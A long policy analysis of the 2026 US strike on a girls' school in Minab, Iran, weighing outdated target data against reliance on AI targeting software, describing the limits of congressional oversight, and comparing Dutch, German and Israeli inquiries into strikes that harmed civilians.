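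The analyst could also have filed a change request, the formal way to correct a database record. None of the officials quoted so far has said whether the analyst did. If so, the fault lies with whoever received the request and did nothing. If not, investigators need to find out whether the analyst knew the procedure existed, or had reason to think a note was enough.

Kaine's letter adds that the building "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Reviewers apparently confirmed the old label several times without comparing it with recent images. The agency's priorities may help explain this. According to The New York Times, it had focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and paid less attention to Iran's navy. When Trump made that navy one of the main targets of the war, planners needed records that had long been a low priority.

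On 7 July CNN reported that people using the target data had ignored warnings, generated by the intelligence systems themselves, that it was out of date. This is hard to judge without knowing how common such warnings were. If thousands of records had the same warning, planners had little reason to single out this target, but ignoring a rare warning would be much harder to excuse. The final report could settle this by stating how many of the first day's targets had the same warning.

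Time pressure may have made this worse. Bloomberg's sources said Trump asked for an overwhelming air attack in the last days of February, which left less time to compile the target list. But the outdated record was already years old, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it to check this building.

The staff cuts at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence probably removed one chance to catch an error that other people had already missed. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the center, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, work that could have added the Minab school. But he also said the list was well known to be out of date while he still worked there, and the center did not exist until late 2022, three years after the analyst's note. Nobody has shown that a fully staffed center would have reviewed the Minab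 school before the end of February.

US forces may have missed another opportunity that day. Iranian news outlets were reporting a strike on a girls' school from 1:47 p.m. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London that worked with Sky News, argued in July that US forces could have reconsidered the target before they attacked the area again that afternoon. If both missiles hit the school at about 11:20, as most witnesses said, a later strike could not have caused most of the deaths. But an investigator should still ask whether anyone monitored those reports and could have stopped the next attack.

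### What part AI played

Investigators considered AI from the beginning. The New York Times reported on 11 March that they had examined whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means were to blame. It also reported that Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, worked with the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting software, to help identify points of interest, but did not create targets directly.

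About a week later, a story on the news site Semafor seemed to clear the software of blame. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation said people had overlooked clear signs that the building was a school, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Crootof (2026) made a related argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published on the legal site Lawfare, and grouped Minab with the strikes in Kunduz and Kabul, both of which the United States had called tragic.

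Bloomberg's reports in September and October seemed to contradict this account. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had found overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Bloomberg's account carries more weight than Semafor's because its sources were describing a nearly finished report. Semafor's sources spoke within about a week of the outside general's appointment, too early to know what the general's investigation would find, and some had already left the military. But outsiders cannot read the report that Bloomberg's sources described, so they cannot tell whether a phrase such as "overreliance on AI" summarises 20 pages of careful findings or a single sentence. The officials may also have had reasons to emphasise one cause over another. Blaming software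 could take attention away from commanders, and blaming old data could protect a programme that the department wants to expand.

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Semafor's sources were describing the source of the mistake. Overreliance is a fault in how people use a tool, so a finding of overreliance is also a finding of human error. For example, if a database listed the building as a barracks, the software proposed it as a target, and a planner approved it without checking a recent image, the bad record would be the result of human neglect, and the planner would also have trusted the software too much. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

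There is little support for claiming either that AI made no difference or that the school would have survived without it, and the accounts would conflict only if one side made the first claim or the other made the second. Human reviewers had reportedly passed the same building several times since 2019, so a slower, more traditional process might well have missed the school again. But when software lets a small staff produce a long list of targets very quickly, they have less attention for each one, which would matter especially in a rushed campaign. According to Airwars' analysis, more targets were attacked in the first days of the war than at the start of any other recent US or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza.

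The claim that Maven recommended the site does not establish that AI was a separate source of error. It would be one if the software found the building by itself and classified it as military. But the software may only have retrieved a target that the database had listed for years, in which case its recommendation added nothing except perhaps an appearance of confirmation. This explanation fits the other reports better, since several of them trace the mistake to an old record.

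David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, told a conference on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but he was giving an opinion, not reporting the inquiry's findings. His statement also leaves the main question open, because a person can make the final decision while relying almost entirely on what a screen shows.

According to CNN, an intelligence system warned users that the data was old, but they ignored the warnings. Some targeting experts quoted by The Decoder hope that more automation will prevent similar mistakes. For example, a program could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. Such a check might have caught the Minab school, which was listed in a public business directory. But it would only have produced another warning, which users could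 have ignored too.

On present evidence, the outdated record is the best-supported cause of the strike, and reliance on AI seems to have made it less likely that anyone would notice the error. The full report could still find that reliance on AI was the more important cause, but it would have to show what the software displayed about the building and which checks staff skipped because of it.

### CENTCOM's position and the UN finding

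Admiral Cooper came closest to an official acknowledgement at the hearing on 19 May. His staff had reviewed 39 incidents described in a newspaper article. He said only one "correlated" with a US strike, which he described as the strike "on the girl's school that is an active IRGC base". Airwars still classes the attack as a "likely" US strike because Cooper linked it to a US operation but did not accept responsibility for the deaths.

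There is some basis for treating the school and the base as one place, as Cooper does. The Associated Press concluded from imagery and maps that the school lay inside the same walled compound as the base, although a fence had separated the two for more than a decade. Reuters found that the school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC, and that some of its pupils were officers' children. Others came from local families with no such connection.

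None of this would make the building a military target. Pupils do not lose their protection because a parent is an officer. Just Security says the key factual dispute is the status of the school building, but accepts that the IRGC Navy's buildings on the same block were a lawful target. It is also open to question whether the base was active. Minab's mayor said that the military had left about 15 years earlier, and Forensic Architecture thought that any remaining activity was probably administrative. The mayor has an interest in saying this, but CENTCOM has published no evidence for its own account.

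The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which had begun examining the strike by 17 March, reported on 18 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school twice, that the building was "the intended point of impact", and that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. In the mission's view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

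The leaked preliminary US finding was that planners deliberately aimed at this building, but did so by mistake because their data was out of date. The mission also found that the building was targeted deliberately, but concluded that the attackers were aware of the danger and went ahead. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's, so it did not find any particular person guilty.

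The Trump administration has not accepted the mission's conclusion. Officials said earlier that the United States would not deliberately target a school, but that does not rebut a charge of recklessness.

The reported chain of errors can support either side. If the analyst's note never left the tool where it was written, the people who approved the target may have known nothing about a school, and the organisation would be mostly responsible. The ignored warnings support the case for individual responsibility, since a planner who sees that the data is old has at least some reason to suspect that the building's use has changed. However, a warning about old data is less specific than a warning about children. To choose between the two accounts, investigators would have to establish who saw which alerts before the launch and what they did next.

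## What Congress can demand and what it is told

Within two weeks of the strike on the Minab school, members of Congress began asking how it had become a target, but the law gives them little right to an answer. Two statutes require the Department of Defense to report to Congress routinely, but neither covers the findings of a particular investigation. Members have to bargain for those, and the majority party has most of the bargaining power.

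### What the department must report

Section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018 requires the Secretary of Defense to send the annual casualty report to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers by 1 May. The Secretary must list each US military operation in the previous year that the department knows or reasonably suspects harmed civilians, with the date, place, type of operation and numbers of dead and injured. The Secretary must also state whether investigators interviewed witnesses or visited the site. The main text must be unclassified, though the Secretary can add a classified annex. The public should receive the unclassified text at the same time as Congress, unless the Secretary certifies that publication would threaten national security.

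Congress will learn little about the Minab strike from this requirement, and will learn it late. The strike took place in February 2026, so it belongs in the report due on 1 May 2027, 14 months later. The report for 2025 reached Congress about three months after its deadline, and section 1057 sets no penalty for lateness. Entries can be very short, as those on Yemen were, because the law requires only a summary of each case, not the investigation behind it. The law does not cover strikes by the Central Intelligence Agency.

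The other statute, section 130f of title 10 of the US Code, requires the Secretary to notify the same committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation. Congress mainly had in mind lethal and capture operations outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict, such as a commando raid on a militant leader in a country where the United States is not openly at war. The statute probably does not cover a missile strike on a building on the first day of an announced air campaign. Even if it does, the committees learn from the notice only that an operation took place, not whom it killed by mistake or why.

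No other standing law appears to entitle Congress to a particular investigation report or to a briefing on preliminary findings. Congress can create such a right for a single case by passing a law that names the report. But a department that has missed one statutory deadline could also miss a new one, so members who strongly want a document try to make funding conditional on receiving it.

### The tools and who can use them

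Each chamber as a whole holds the power to compel evidence and delegates it to its committees. The majority party chairs those committees and has most of the votes on them.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing |
| Hearing | A committee, usually on its chair's decision | Public questioning, though witnesses may decline to answer |
| Closed briefing | Members whom the department agrees to brief | Nothing |
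| Subpoena | A committee, or its chair where the rules allow | Documents and testimony, if someone enforces it |
| Resolution of inquiry | Any member of the House | Usually a committee vote, but not the documents |
| Request to the inspector general | Any member | Nothing, because the inspector general chooses what to review |
| Request to the Government Accountability Office | In practice, committee leaders of either party | An audit, with a general right to see agency records |
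| Hold on a nomination | Any senator | Delay |
| Funding limit | Majorities in both chambers, plus the President's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto | Loss of money until the department complies |

Departments don't have to answer letters from the minority, because the minority can't win the vote needed to compel a response. The Justice Department said in a 2017 opinion that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee has delegated it to them. Departments often answer such letters anyway because they need members' goodwill.

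One exception is a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request information that an agency "shall" then supply. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue under this law, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. It remains unclear how much force the law has, and it does not cover the armed services committees.

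If an official refuses to comply with a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold that official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It has long declined to do so when the President has claimed a legal privilege over the subpoenaed material. A committee can try a civil lawsuit instead, but the case may continue after that Congress ends.

Some of Congress's weaker tools are still useful. A resolution of inquiry asks the President or directs a department head to provide facts. If the committee doesn't act on it within a set period, its sponsor can usually force a House floor vote, so the majority has to vote publicly against disclosure. However, the majority can also vote to stop that period from running. An inspector general may review a subject that the majority would rather avoid. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Department of Defense's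 inspector general began examining in May whether US forces had followed the established targeting framework in their strikes on alleged drug boats. The Secretary can halt such a review to protect national security, but must give Congress the reasons.

Holds attract a lot of attention relative to what they achieve. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville delayed hundreds of military promotions for about ten months over the Defense Department's policy on travel for abortions, but the department kept the policy.

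Members of Congress are eligible to see classified information because of their office, without the background check that an official needs. But the agency that holds a document still decides whether they need to know what is in it. When Congress was debating the 2026 defence bill, PBS reported that senators had the clearance to watch footage of a boat strike but could see it only if the department chose to show it to them. A senator on the armed services committee can therefore be eligible to read the Minab report without having been given a copy.

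### Letters and hearings on Minab

More than 120 House Democrats, led by Representative Sara Jacobs, wrote to Hegseth on 12 March, the day after The New York Times reported the preliminary finding. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes their questions about artificial intelligence. They asked what role it had, if any, in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations during the campaign, and at what point a human reviewed the results. They also asked whether the military had used the Maven Smart System to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

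The questions about Maven were well chosen because officials could answer yes or no without describing how the software works. But the answers could still be unhelpful, since a planner who compared the target with the outdated database entry could claim to have verified it. It would have been more useful to ask what the planner looked at and how old that information was.

The department does not appear to have answered publicly. In a video released the day before the letter, Admiral Cooper had confirmed that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data, but his statement gave no information about the school.

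Hearings produced slightly more. Stewart and Ali reported that Cooper would not confirm the leaked finding in May and called the investigation "complex" because, he said, the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. But his remark linking the school to a US strike, made under questioning that month, is the nearest thing to an official acknowledgement so far. A general answering questions on camera will sometimes disclose more than a press office replying to a letter. However, each member usually has only about five minutes, so a witness can often say that an investigation is nearly finished and add nothing more.

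The chair also decides how often hearings are held. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and colleagues wrote to Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, that the strike might be remembered as one of the worst errors in modern US military history. Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth faces bipartisan retaliation that would freeze his travel budget* quotes that letter and a complaint that the committee had yet to hold an open hearing on the Iran war. In May, senators had been able to question Cooper about civilian harm, but not at a hearing devoted to the war.

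On 13 July, 25 Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper together. Gillibrand led the group, which included Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the armed services committee. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff, made four demands, with a deadline of 20 July:

1. to finish the investigation promptly and give Congress the complete, unredacted version;
2. to give Congress an unclassified version suitable for the public;
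3. to submit a plan setting out specific corrective actions;
4. to brief Congress on the investigation and on the steps to prevent similar errors.

The senators asked for two versions of the same report, which answers in advance the objection that it contains secrets. They also asked for both an explanation of the errors and a plan to fix them, so a frank account alone would not have met their request.

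In their July letter, the senators wrote about outdated records, ignored warnings and whether the department had enough trained targeting staff, but did not mention artificial intelligence. Their focus probably reflects what the press had reported by then, when an outdated record looked like the main cause. Bloomberg did not report overreliance on AI until two months later. A complete report would presumably cover the software anyway, but a department that wanted to answer the July letter narrowly could have discussed databases without answering the March questions.

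The department replied that day, but said only that the investigation was ongoing. It seems to have missed the deadline, and the senators could not penalise it for that.

### The clause on travel money

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already gone further in June, when it approved its version of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Military Times. Section 354 would withhold most of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the department handed over a list of overdue material. Unlike the letters, the bill had the backing of a committee with a Republican majority, and Wicker himself reported it to the Senate.

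The clause, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the whole Office of the Secretary of Defense to 25 per cent of its travel money for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, until the Secretary had met seven conditions. News stories described it, somewhat inaccurately, as a 75 per cent cut to Hegseth's travel budget.

One condition, on civilian harm, would require the Secretary to give the armed services committees of both chambers the unredacted investigations of four strikes, with all relevant supporting documents. The four are the Minab strike and the three Yemen strikes of April 2025 that the department has accepted killed civilians. The bill describes the 28 April strike as an attack on barracks warehouses, but the department's critics say it hit a detention centre full of migrants.

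The supporting documents may matter more than the report. An investigator could write in a summary that staff had relied too heavily on software, but a committee would need these documents to check what the software had displayed. The July letter asked for the complete investigation but did not mention supporting documents.

The remaining conditions cover other disputes. The Secretary would have to submit unedited video of the boat strikes, an overdue report on support for Ukraine, and a special operations investigation ordered in January 2026, which Military Times links to the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Secretary would also have to submit the procedures for notifying Congress about sensitive activities under section 130g, a section near the notification law described above. The committee presumably does not have those procedures already.

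The clause is tightly drafted in some ways. It lists each strike by date and does not let the Secretary waive it, whereas the preceding section, on foreign-made connected vehicles at military bases, includes a national security waiver. The department's comptroller would have to report the office's travel spending every 30 days, so the committees could check whether it was staying within the cap.

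The clause's main weakness is that the money stays frozen until the Secretary has met all seven conditions. If Hegseth were willing to release the Minab report but determined to withhold the boat videos, releasing the report would free no money, so the clause would give him no financial reason to do it. Tying a separate share of the budget to each item would have worked better. The cap also applies only to one year's money for one office, so officials willing to travel less can wait for the year to end.

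The clause also would not provide the public with any information directly. The documents would go to two committees, which would have to handle any classified parts in secret.

The Republican-led committee was willing to hold back travel money but narrowly refused to restrict the war. Military Times reported that an amendment to bar spending on operations against Iran without congressional authorisation, and to tie more travel money to a report on the war's effect on readiness, failed by 13 votes to 14.

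The House position is less clear than the press suggested. The Washington Times reported that the House Armed Services Committee had not included a travel cut, but a subcommittee draft that the committee published lists a section 1047 with the same title as the Senate clause. The House section may have had different conditions, or the full committee may have dropped it. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* states that the bill that left the committee does require transparency and reporting on the Minab investigation. Leaving out a funding limit would make a reporting requirement easier to pass, but also easier to ignore.

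The clause then stalled in disputes over other issues. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in mid-July because they opposed the war with Iran, and many of them regarded a vote for the bill as a vote for the war. In the same week, 25 of them demanded the Minab report, but blocking the bill held up the only measure that would have penalized withholding it from Congress. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter identification bill that did not have enough support in the Senate.

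After the House vote, the bill still needed the Senate's approval. It does not seem to have become law since, so the travel clause remains a proposal. Raw Story expected the House and Senate to negotiate over the clause at length, and they could keep, weaken or drop it. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again. Delay also shrinks the penalty, because the office keeps spending its travel money in the meantime.

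Another provision of the same Senate bill could eventually matter more for AI. According to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would write into law the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, including standards for human judgement and a central repository for incident reports. If the final law covered targeting software and gave the committees access, they could learn about faults routinely, without bargaining for information after each strike. The summary does not specify either point.

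### Whether the boat-strike limit worked

Congress had used the same method a year earlier. In September 2025 US forces attacked a boat off Venezuela that they said was carrying drugs, then struck again and killed two survivors. The 2026 defence act withheld a quarter of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he gave the armed services committees "unedited video of strikes" (as quoted by Raw Story) against designated terrorist organisations in US Southern Command's region. Lawmakers also wanted the specific order behind the attacks, according to the Washington Times.

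The results were poor, as far as outsiders can tell. Hegseth refused to publish the footage of the September attack and showed it only to members of the two committees, Military Times reported. The threat of losing money may have helped bring about that viewing, although public pressure was also intense. But the law seems to require much more than footage of one attack, and by mid-June 2026 the military had disclosed 64 boat strikes, which had killed at least 191 people.

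The best evidence that the limit fell short is that the Senate committee repeated it. In its 2027 bill, the committee asks for the boat videos in almost exactly the same words and raises the share of travel money at stake from 25 to 75 per cent. The committee may have repeated the request simply because new strikes had produced new videos, but that would not explain the much larger penalty.

The 2026 limit was probably easier to resist because its wording was vague. It left unclear which strikes it covered and whether showing a video in a closed room counted as providing it. The Minab condition is harder to evade on both points because it names a specific investigation, and the committee can check whether it has received that investigation and its documents.

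Partial access allowed some oversight. Wicker reviewed the September attack and concluded that there was "no evidence of war crimes", while human rights organisations and Democrats continued to say that the boat strikes violated international law. According to Raw Story, the committee kept demanding the full footage and the orders after Wicker, its chairman, had reached that conclusion, which makes the demands harder to dismiss as a partisan attempt to convict someone. A committee can accept that a strike was lawful and still want the evidence, partly so that members who disagree with the chairman can check it.

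### The case for withholding, and the replies

The only reason the department has publicly given for keeping the Minab findings from Congress is that the investigation is unfinished. This reason has some merit, because early conclusions can be wrong and political pressure can complicate a later trial. Members who have seen a provisional finding may also leak it or defend it after the evidence has changed.

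These are good reasons to label a briefing as provisional and leave out individual names, but weaker reasons to give no briefing at all. General Campbell admitted the Kunduz mistake to senators within days, and his investigators still finished their work. The department also controls how long a review stays unfinished. The Jerusalem Post reported that it delayed the standard intelligence review of the Minab strike, and it can hardly withhold a briefing indefinitely because of a delay it helped cause. If Bloomberg's sources are right that the report was nearly done for months and that officials were waiting for the elections, this argument stopped applying well before October.

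Administrations of both parties tend to cite secrecy in such disputes. The Minab report probably does contain secrets, such as how US agencies collect intelligence in Iran and how the targeting software ranks its results, and every additional reader adds some risk of a leak. But the armed services committees routinely handle such secrets and cannot oversee classified programmes without them. Classification is a good reason to refuse a newspaper the whole report, but for a committee with secure rooms and cleared staff, it is mostly a reason to restrict where members read it.

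The constitutional argument is the most far-reaching. The President is commander in chief, and presidents of both parties have claimed a privilege to withhold confidential advice and sensitive military information from Congress. The administration has not publicly made this claim about Minab. If it did, the claim would be fairly strong for a lawyer's private advice before the strike, because advisers who expect Congress to read their words may be less frank. It would be much weaker for an investigator's account of how a school stayed listed in a database as a military building. Congress pays for that database and has constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces. It can't sensibly decide whether the database needs more staff or different software without knowing how the database failed.

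A president would also have a weak case for objecting that a cap on office travel funds lets Congress command the military indirectly, because the cap leaves every commander free to fight as before. The objection would be serious if Congress had withheld fuel or ammunition until it approved of a particular operation.

Courts have mostly avoided deciding such disputes. In a 1977 case about national security wiretaps, a federal appeals court told the two branches that under the Constitution they should look for a compromise. Here, a compromise could let members of the two committees read the full report and its exhibits in a secure room, with job titles replacing junior officers' names, and the department could publish an unclassified version later. That is close to what the senators requested in July, and the department could agree to it without conceding that Congress had any legal right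 to the report.

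## How other countries investigate and inform parliament

In the US Congress, the minority can ask for an investigation report but cannot compel the Department of Defense to provide it. Some legislatures give their members more power. A quarter of the German parliament's defence committee can force a full inquiry, and a single member of the Dutch parliament can demand information from a minister. Israel relies more on military lawyers and the courts. None of these arrangements guarantees a true answer, and the Dutch parliament has received an untrue one.

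### The Netherlands: Hawija, 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq. The explosives inside went off and wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood. The strike killed at least 70 civilians, according to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament.

The Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they request, unless this would harm the interests of the state. In June 2015, after a Dutch air strike on Hawija, Iraq, had killed civilians, Defence Minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert told members that, as far as the ministry knew, Dutch forces had not been involved in any civilian casualties. Parliament learned the details only in November 2019, after the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS had identified the strike. Ank Bijleveld, by then the defence minister, admitted that the 2015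 answer had been wrong.

Parliament asked for an independent inquiry, and in November 2020 Bijleveld appointed a commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The commission had to establish how the strike came to kill civilians and what lessons to draw, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025). The commission could not compel testimony or the production of documents. Parliament can compel both through a formal parliamentary inquiry, but only if a majority votes for one.

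The commission reported in January 2025, more than four years after its appointment. In a 2026 debate in the Dutch parliament, a member listed its main conclusions. She or he said the commission had found that the Netherlands knowingly took a risk by understaffing its team at the mission's headquarters and failed to develop its own intelligence, and that the ministry kept a disorderly archive and obstructed the search for the truth. *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording*, a motion by two other members, Nordkamp and Van Baarle (2025), cited the commission's conclusion that the cabinet had repeatedly given parliament wrong, incomplete and late information. All three members were politicians arguing a case, but the ministry had already conceded the central point in 2019.

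In late March 2025, two months after the report, the ministry traced a video filmed from a Dutch F-16 the morning after the attack. The commission watched it on 31 March and sharpened its conclusions in a letter two days later, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence. In written questions, members of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, quoted the commission's complaint that "a crucial source" had been withheld. They also asked whether the ministry had misinformed the commission about a second battle damage assessment. The Dutch Ministry of Defence answered that only one existed and pointed to four further inquiries it had announced.

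Legal powers might have helped the commission, though perhaps less than expected, since a summons would not have helped anyone find a missing recording. But a Socialist Party member told the Dutch parliament in a 2025 debate that the minister and the ministry's top civil servant had watched footage of the damage the day after the attack. If so, questioning them under oath might have revealed that the footage existed.

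The Netherlands spent about €4.4 million on projects in Hawija but paid nothing to individual families. Brekelmans (2025), then the defence minister, told parliament that the commission had offered that year to advise on further support for the community. By early 2026 new projects were under way or planned. Ten years after a strike, rebuilding a power supply is much easier than identifying the dead and their relatives, but such projects don't acknowledge individual deaths.

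### Germany: Kunduz, 2009

On 4 September 2009, six years before the US attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the German colonel Georg Klein had US jets bomb two fuel tankers near the city. The Taliban had hijacked the tankers, which had then become stuck on a sandbank. An informant had told the Germans that only insurgents were there, but villagers had come to collect fuel. Meloni (2021), in *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights*, puts the number of civilians killed and injured at around a hundred.

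Defence Minister Franz Josef Jung at first said that the bombs had killed only Taliban. Four days after the strike, Chancellor Angela Merkel told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that reports of civilian victims conflicted, and promised a full investigation. Within days, German military police wrote a report containing evidence of civilian deaths, but the public did not learn of it until the newspaper Bild revealed it on 26 November, two months after the federal election on 27 September. The head of the armed forces and a senior defence ministry official lost their posts that day. Jung, who had since become labour minister, resigned the next day.

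In December the Bundestag's defence committee turned itself into a committee of inquiry. The German constitution requires it to do so if a quarter of its members ask, and it can then summon witnesses and demand government files. The opposition can therefore start an investigation that the governing parties do not want.

The committee took almost two years and heard much of the evidence in private. Its members split largely along party lines. The governing parties concluded that Colonel Klein had acted in good faith, while the opposition was far more critical of both him and the ministry. The power to compel evidence gave both sides better evidence but didn't settle their dispute. It also didn't cause the resignations, which came before the committee had started work.

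Federal prosecutors opened a formal criminal case in March 2010 and closed it a month later. Under German law, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the commander is certain that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The prosecutors accepted that Klein believed only insurgents were present, so it did not matter for this charge whether a more careful officer would have doubted the informant. Germany offered the affected families $5,000 each without admitting liability. The army later promoted Klein to general.

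Abdul Hanan, an Afghan who lost two sons in the strike, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. He argued that Germany had not investigated the deaths as effectively as the right to life requires. The court first had to decide whether the European Convention on Human Rights applied to bombs dropped in Afghanistan.

In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the convention's duty to investigate applied because Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers, German and international law already obliged it to investigate, and Afghan authorities were legally unable to do so. The first reason would apply to many Western deployments, since states that send troops abroad usually insist on prosecuting their own soldiers.

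The judges nevertheless ruled unanimously against Hanan, holding that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the court's summary in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). They considered that Germany had established the facts reliably enough to judge whether the use of force was lawful. Much of the evidence about what Klein believed came from radio recordings and infrared footage, which soldiers could not easily have altered. The court also counted the Bundestag's inquiry as public scrutiny.

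The ruling disappointed the human rights lawyers at ECCHR, a Berlin organisation, but they welcomed its confirmation that Germany had to investigate (*European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility*, 2021). Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) describes the finding of no violation as unconvincing. Critics have a point that prosecutors who rely on military evidence and never question villagers will learn little about the victims, but the recordings were better evidence of what Klein believed than the villagers' testimony could have been. The judgment gives European governments a duty to investigate that relatives can enforce in court, but it does not require a prosecution or bind the United States.

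### Israel: fact-finding before criminal investigation

Israel's military has a permanent body, the Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, for inquiries that commanders in other countries usually assign case by case. Created in 2014, it belongs to the General Staff and is separate from the operational units it examines. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a former consultant to the Israeli commission that led to the mechanism, describes how a case moves through the system.

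Military prosecutors first screen an allegation. If the alleged act could not be lawful combat, such as looting or abusing a detainee, they can send the case straight to the military police for a criminal investigation. A strike that killed civilians may have been lawful or a reasonable mistake, so prosecutors often refer it to the fact-finders. The Military Advocate General, who heads the military's legal corps, then uses the findings to decide whether there is a reasonable suspicion of a crime.

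Soldiers must cooperate with the fact-finders, but prosecutors cannot use the fact-finders' material as evidence, so the military police have to collect everything again. The purpose of this separation is sensible, since soldiers are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission can't be used to convict them, and the army can learn from it quickly. But it also means that criminal investigators may start long after memories have faded and the site has changed.

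Israel's Military Advocate General is independent of commanders on legal questions and, unlike a US military lawyer, can overrule them. But officers under the same general also advise on strikes. A researcher at the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din calls this a conflict of interest in +972 Magazine's *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*. Just Security counters, in effect, that advice and prosecution are handled by separate departments, with only the Military Advocate General overseeing both. That separation is a reasonably good safeguard in ordinary cases, but it would be weaker in a case that depended on legal advice the general had approved.

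### The World Central Kitchen inquiry

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, on a coastal road in Gaza, killing seven people, including Zomi Frankcom, an Australian. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly accepted responsibility the next day. Fact-finders began work that day and finished on 4 April, and the military published a summary on 5 April. It removed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three others.

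Australia appointed Mark Binskin, a former chief of its defence force, to review the Israeli response. He had no power to compel evidence, but Israel let him question the head of the fact-finding mechanism and watch 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound. The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) gives a much fuller account than Israel's public statement.

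Drone operators had seen a guard on an aid truck fire into the air, and a brigade officer took this as a sign that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. The brigade did not have the approved plan for the charity's movements. It asked to strike the cars while they stood near the aid trucks, but higher command refused. The division commander also prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. When the cars drove off, brigade staff decided the cars had become legitimate targets.

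Binskin thought the fact-finders had identified most of the major problems, although they had not yet spoken to the charity or its security company. Their speed impressed him, and he doubted that Australia's military could have punished anyone so quickly. He was less satisfied with the public summary, which did not explain that the plan had failed to reach the brigade or that the logos on the car roofs were invisible to the drones at night. The summary also did not distinguish the first strike from the next two. Binskin attributed the first to mistaken identity, but the next two broke the Israeli military's rules because nobody identified the cars again before firing. He estimated that the first strike killed one person and the other two killed six.

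He expected the Military Advocate General to decide on a criminal investigation within one or two months of receiving the completed findings. The decision came on 19 August 2026, more than two years after the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Rollout of IDF alleged Gaza war crimes probe delayed again, source unclear* reported that pressure from outside the legal corps, and possibly from outside the military, seemed to have delayed the announcement.

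The chief military prosecutor decided the case because the Military Advocate General knew someone involved. He found serious failures but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. The Israeli military (the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF) published the reasoning in *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents Examined by the General Staff* (2026). It differs from Binskin's account in ways that favour the officers. It lists the cars' departure from their agreed route among the reasons they aroused suspicion, whereas Binskin concluded that the route played no part because the brigade had already decided to fire. It omits the refused request, the division commander's direction and the breach of rules in the second and third strikes.

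In 2024 the military itself found that the strikes that killed most of the victims breached the rules of engagement. Such a breach is not automatically a crime, and the prosecutor may have had evidence that Binskin lacked, but a prosecutor who decides not to investigate should explain why that finding did not justify an investigation. Israel's ambassador to Australia called the strike a "reasonable mistake", according to SBS News' *What the case of a slain Australian reveals about accountability for 'mistakes'* (2026). That description might fit the first strike, but it is harder to apply to the other two.

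World Central Kitchen (2026) rejected the decision and called the account inconsistent with the full truth. In 2024, the charity had asked for an independent commission, arguing that the IDF could not credibly investigate its own failure (quoted in BBC, *IDF failures led to aid workers' deaths*).

### How many Gaza cases lead to charges

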